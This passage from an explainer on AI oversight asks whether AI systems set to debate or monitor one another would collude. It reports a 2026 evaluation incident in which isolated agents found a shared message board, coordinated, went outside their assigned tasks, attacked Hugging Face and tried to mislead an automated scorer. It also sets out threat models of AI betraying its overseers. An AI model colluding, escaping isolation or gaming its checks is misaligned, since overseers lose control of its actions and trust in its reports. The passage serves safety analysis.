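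Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar case in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare the overseers to children who govern a city of sociopaths and reward informers from a chest of treasure. The rewards work only until the sociopaths can take the chest. They also argue that a monitor has to be clever enough to see through the other systems' tricks but not so clever that it might betray its overseers. The temptation to betray them would be greatest when people use such systems to build an aligned superintelligence, because success would end the other systems' chances of gaining control.

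A simple inequality shows what this argument depends on. Suppose a plot succeeds with probability p and gives each participant a share worth s, while reporting the plot earns a reward r. If failure is worth nothing, joining pays when

p × s > r

If s is 0.5 and r is 0.05, a system gains by joining whenever the plot has more than a 10% chance of success. Raising the reward to 0.2 raises the threshold to 40%. Yudkowsky and Soares expect p to approach 1 as systems become more capable, while people can't offer a reward larger than what they control.

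Training models with opposed rewards may not prevent them from colluding. Two models could not both benefit from a deal if one's gain were always the other's loss, but debaters' rewards are opposed only within the debate, and both might prefer an outcome in which neither remains under human control. This argument is strongest for systems that have such long-term aims and can verify each other's commitments. Verification is hard for current models, because they are networks with billions of weights and nobody knows how to prove in general what one of them will do. Copies of one model can collude more easily, because each can expect the others to reason as it does.

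### What makes collusion hard

Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about advanced technology, replied in 2022 that designers can choose conditions under which collusion is likely to fail. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* restates this argument from Drexler's earlier report, *Reframing Superintelligence*. Drexler claims only that some designs would prevent deceptive collusion, so people could use systems they do not trust to check one another.

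In these designs, many systems would have to take part for a plot to succeed, and a single defector could expose it. The systems would have different training histories, knowledge and aims, and some would be tasked with finding faults in the others' work. They could communicate only through a few limited channels. Each would handle a problem as a single decision, with no memory of earlier ones, and would know little about the wider situation. Drexler argues that many of these features are useful even apart from preventing collusion. For example, varied proposals and independent critics improve answers, and fixed models without memory give more stable results.

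Each feature weakens part of the case for coordination. One-off decisions remove the future rounds that sustain a deal, and narrow channels make it harder to agree on one or to verify a commitment. Rewards for exposing others increase r. Adding more systems reduces p if they decide independently. If each of 20 systems has a 5% chance of reporting a plot, the chance that none does is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. But if the 20 are copies that all reach the same decision, that chance is still 95%, so adding systems helps little unless they differ from one another.

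Many arrangements in use or under study have few of these features. Debate often involves two copies of one model that read each other's arguments. Developers run many copies of the same agent, and often give agents memory and shared tools to make them more useful. Models from different companies also learn from much of the same text. Drexler's argument therefore gives designers conditions to aim for, but it does not justify trusting an arrangement merely because it contains several models. No one has shown that the conditions would hold against systems much more capable than their designers, which might find channels that nobody had thought to close.

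### Agents that were meant to be separate

In July 2026, agents that were meant to work in isolation found a way to communicate during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents did so through shared infrastructure, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two researchers from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research carried out the investigation.

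Many of the agents had impossible tasks and looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Of 533 agents that had already been using the message board for several hours, over 90% quickly joined the attack, although agents recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. In their reasoning, they cited the value of the information to the group and a general inclination to help their peers. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information that only others could use.

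The table compares the incident with Drexler's conditions.

| Condition that makes collusion harder | The incident |
|---|---|
| Many systems, all of which must take part | About 1,200 agents, but the efforts did not need all of them |
| Different histories and opposed aims | Mostly one model, with a common interest in passing the same scorer |
| Limited communication | A message board open to any agent that found it |
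| Single decisions without memory | Several days of repeated exchanges |
| Little knowledge of the wider situation | Agents pooled what they learned |

Putting agents in separate environments therefore did not guarantee the separation that theorems about multiple provers assume. The developer had not anticipated the channel. Using many agents did not prevent the problem either, because once a few had found a way to communicate, others could discover it and join them.

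The incident is much weaker evidence that models with conflicting aims would plan to deceive their overseers. The agents had similar aims, and their tasks did not reward them for exposing each other. They also began cooperating after finding a channel, rather than following a prior plan. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, although they worked hard to mislead the automated scorer. An unreleased OpenAI model was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%.

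The agents also did not need the kind of mutual verification that Yudkowsky describes. They adopted rules for assigning work and vetoing each other's plans, but these sometimes broke down. After cases of mistaken identity, some agents began to sign messages cryptographically, and at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Checking a signature can confirm who sent a message, but not whether the sender will keep a promise. Some agents helped others at a risk to themselves, so a theory of collusion based only on self-interest may miss part of the danger. The investigators did not study how this behaviour arose in training. They also had to rely heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues describe those agents as often unreliable.

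Current models act against one another when their task or training requires it. The solver and critic in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues did so despite sharing weights, and so did the monitor in AISI's escape tests. Even copies of one model therefore do not automatically collude. But these models had little to gain by cooperating, so the results do not show what a monitor would do if reporting another system meant giving up a goal it prioritized over its reward.
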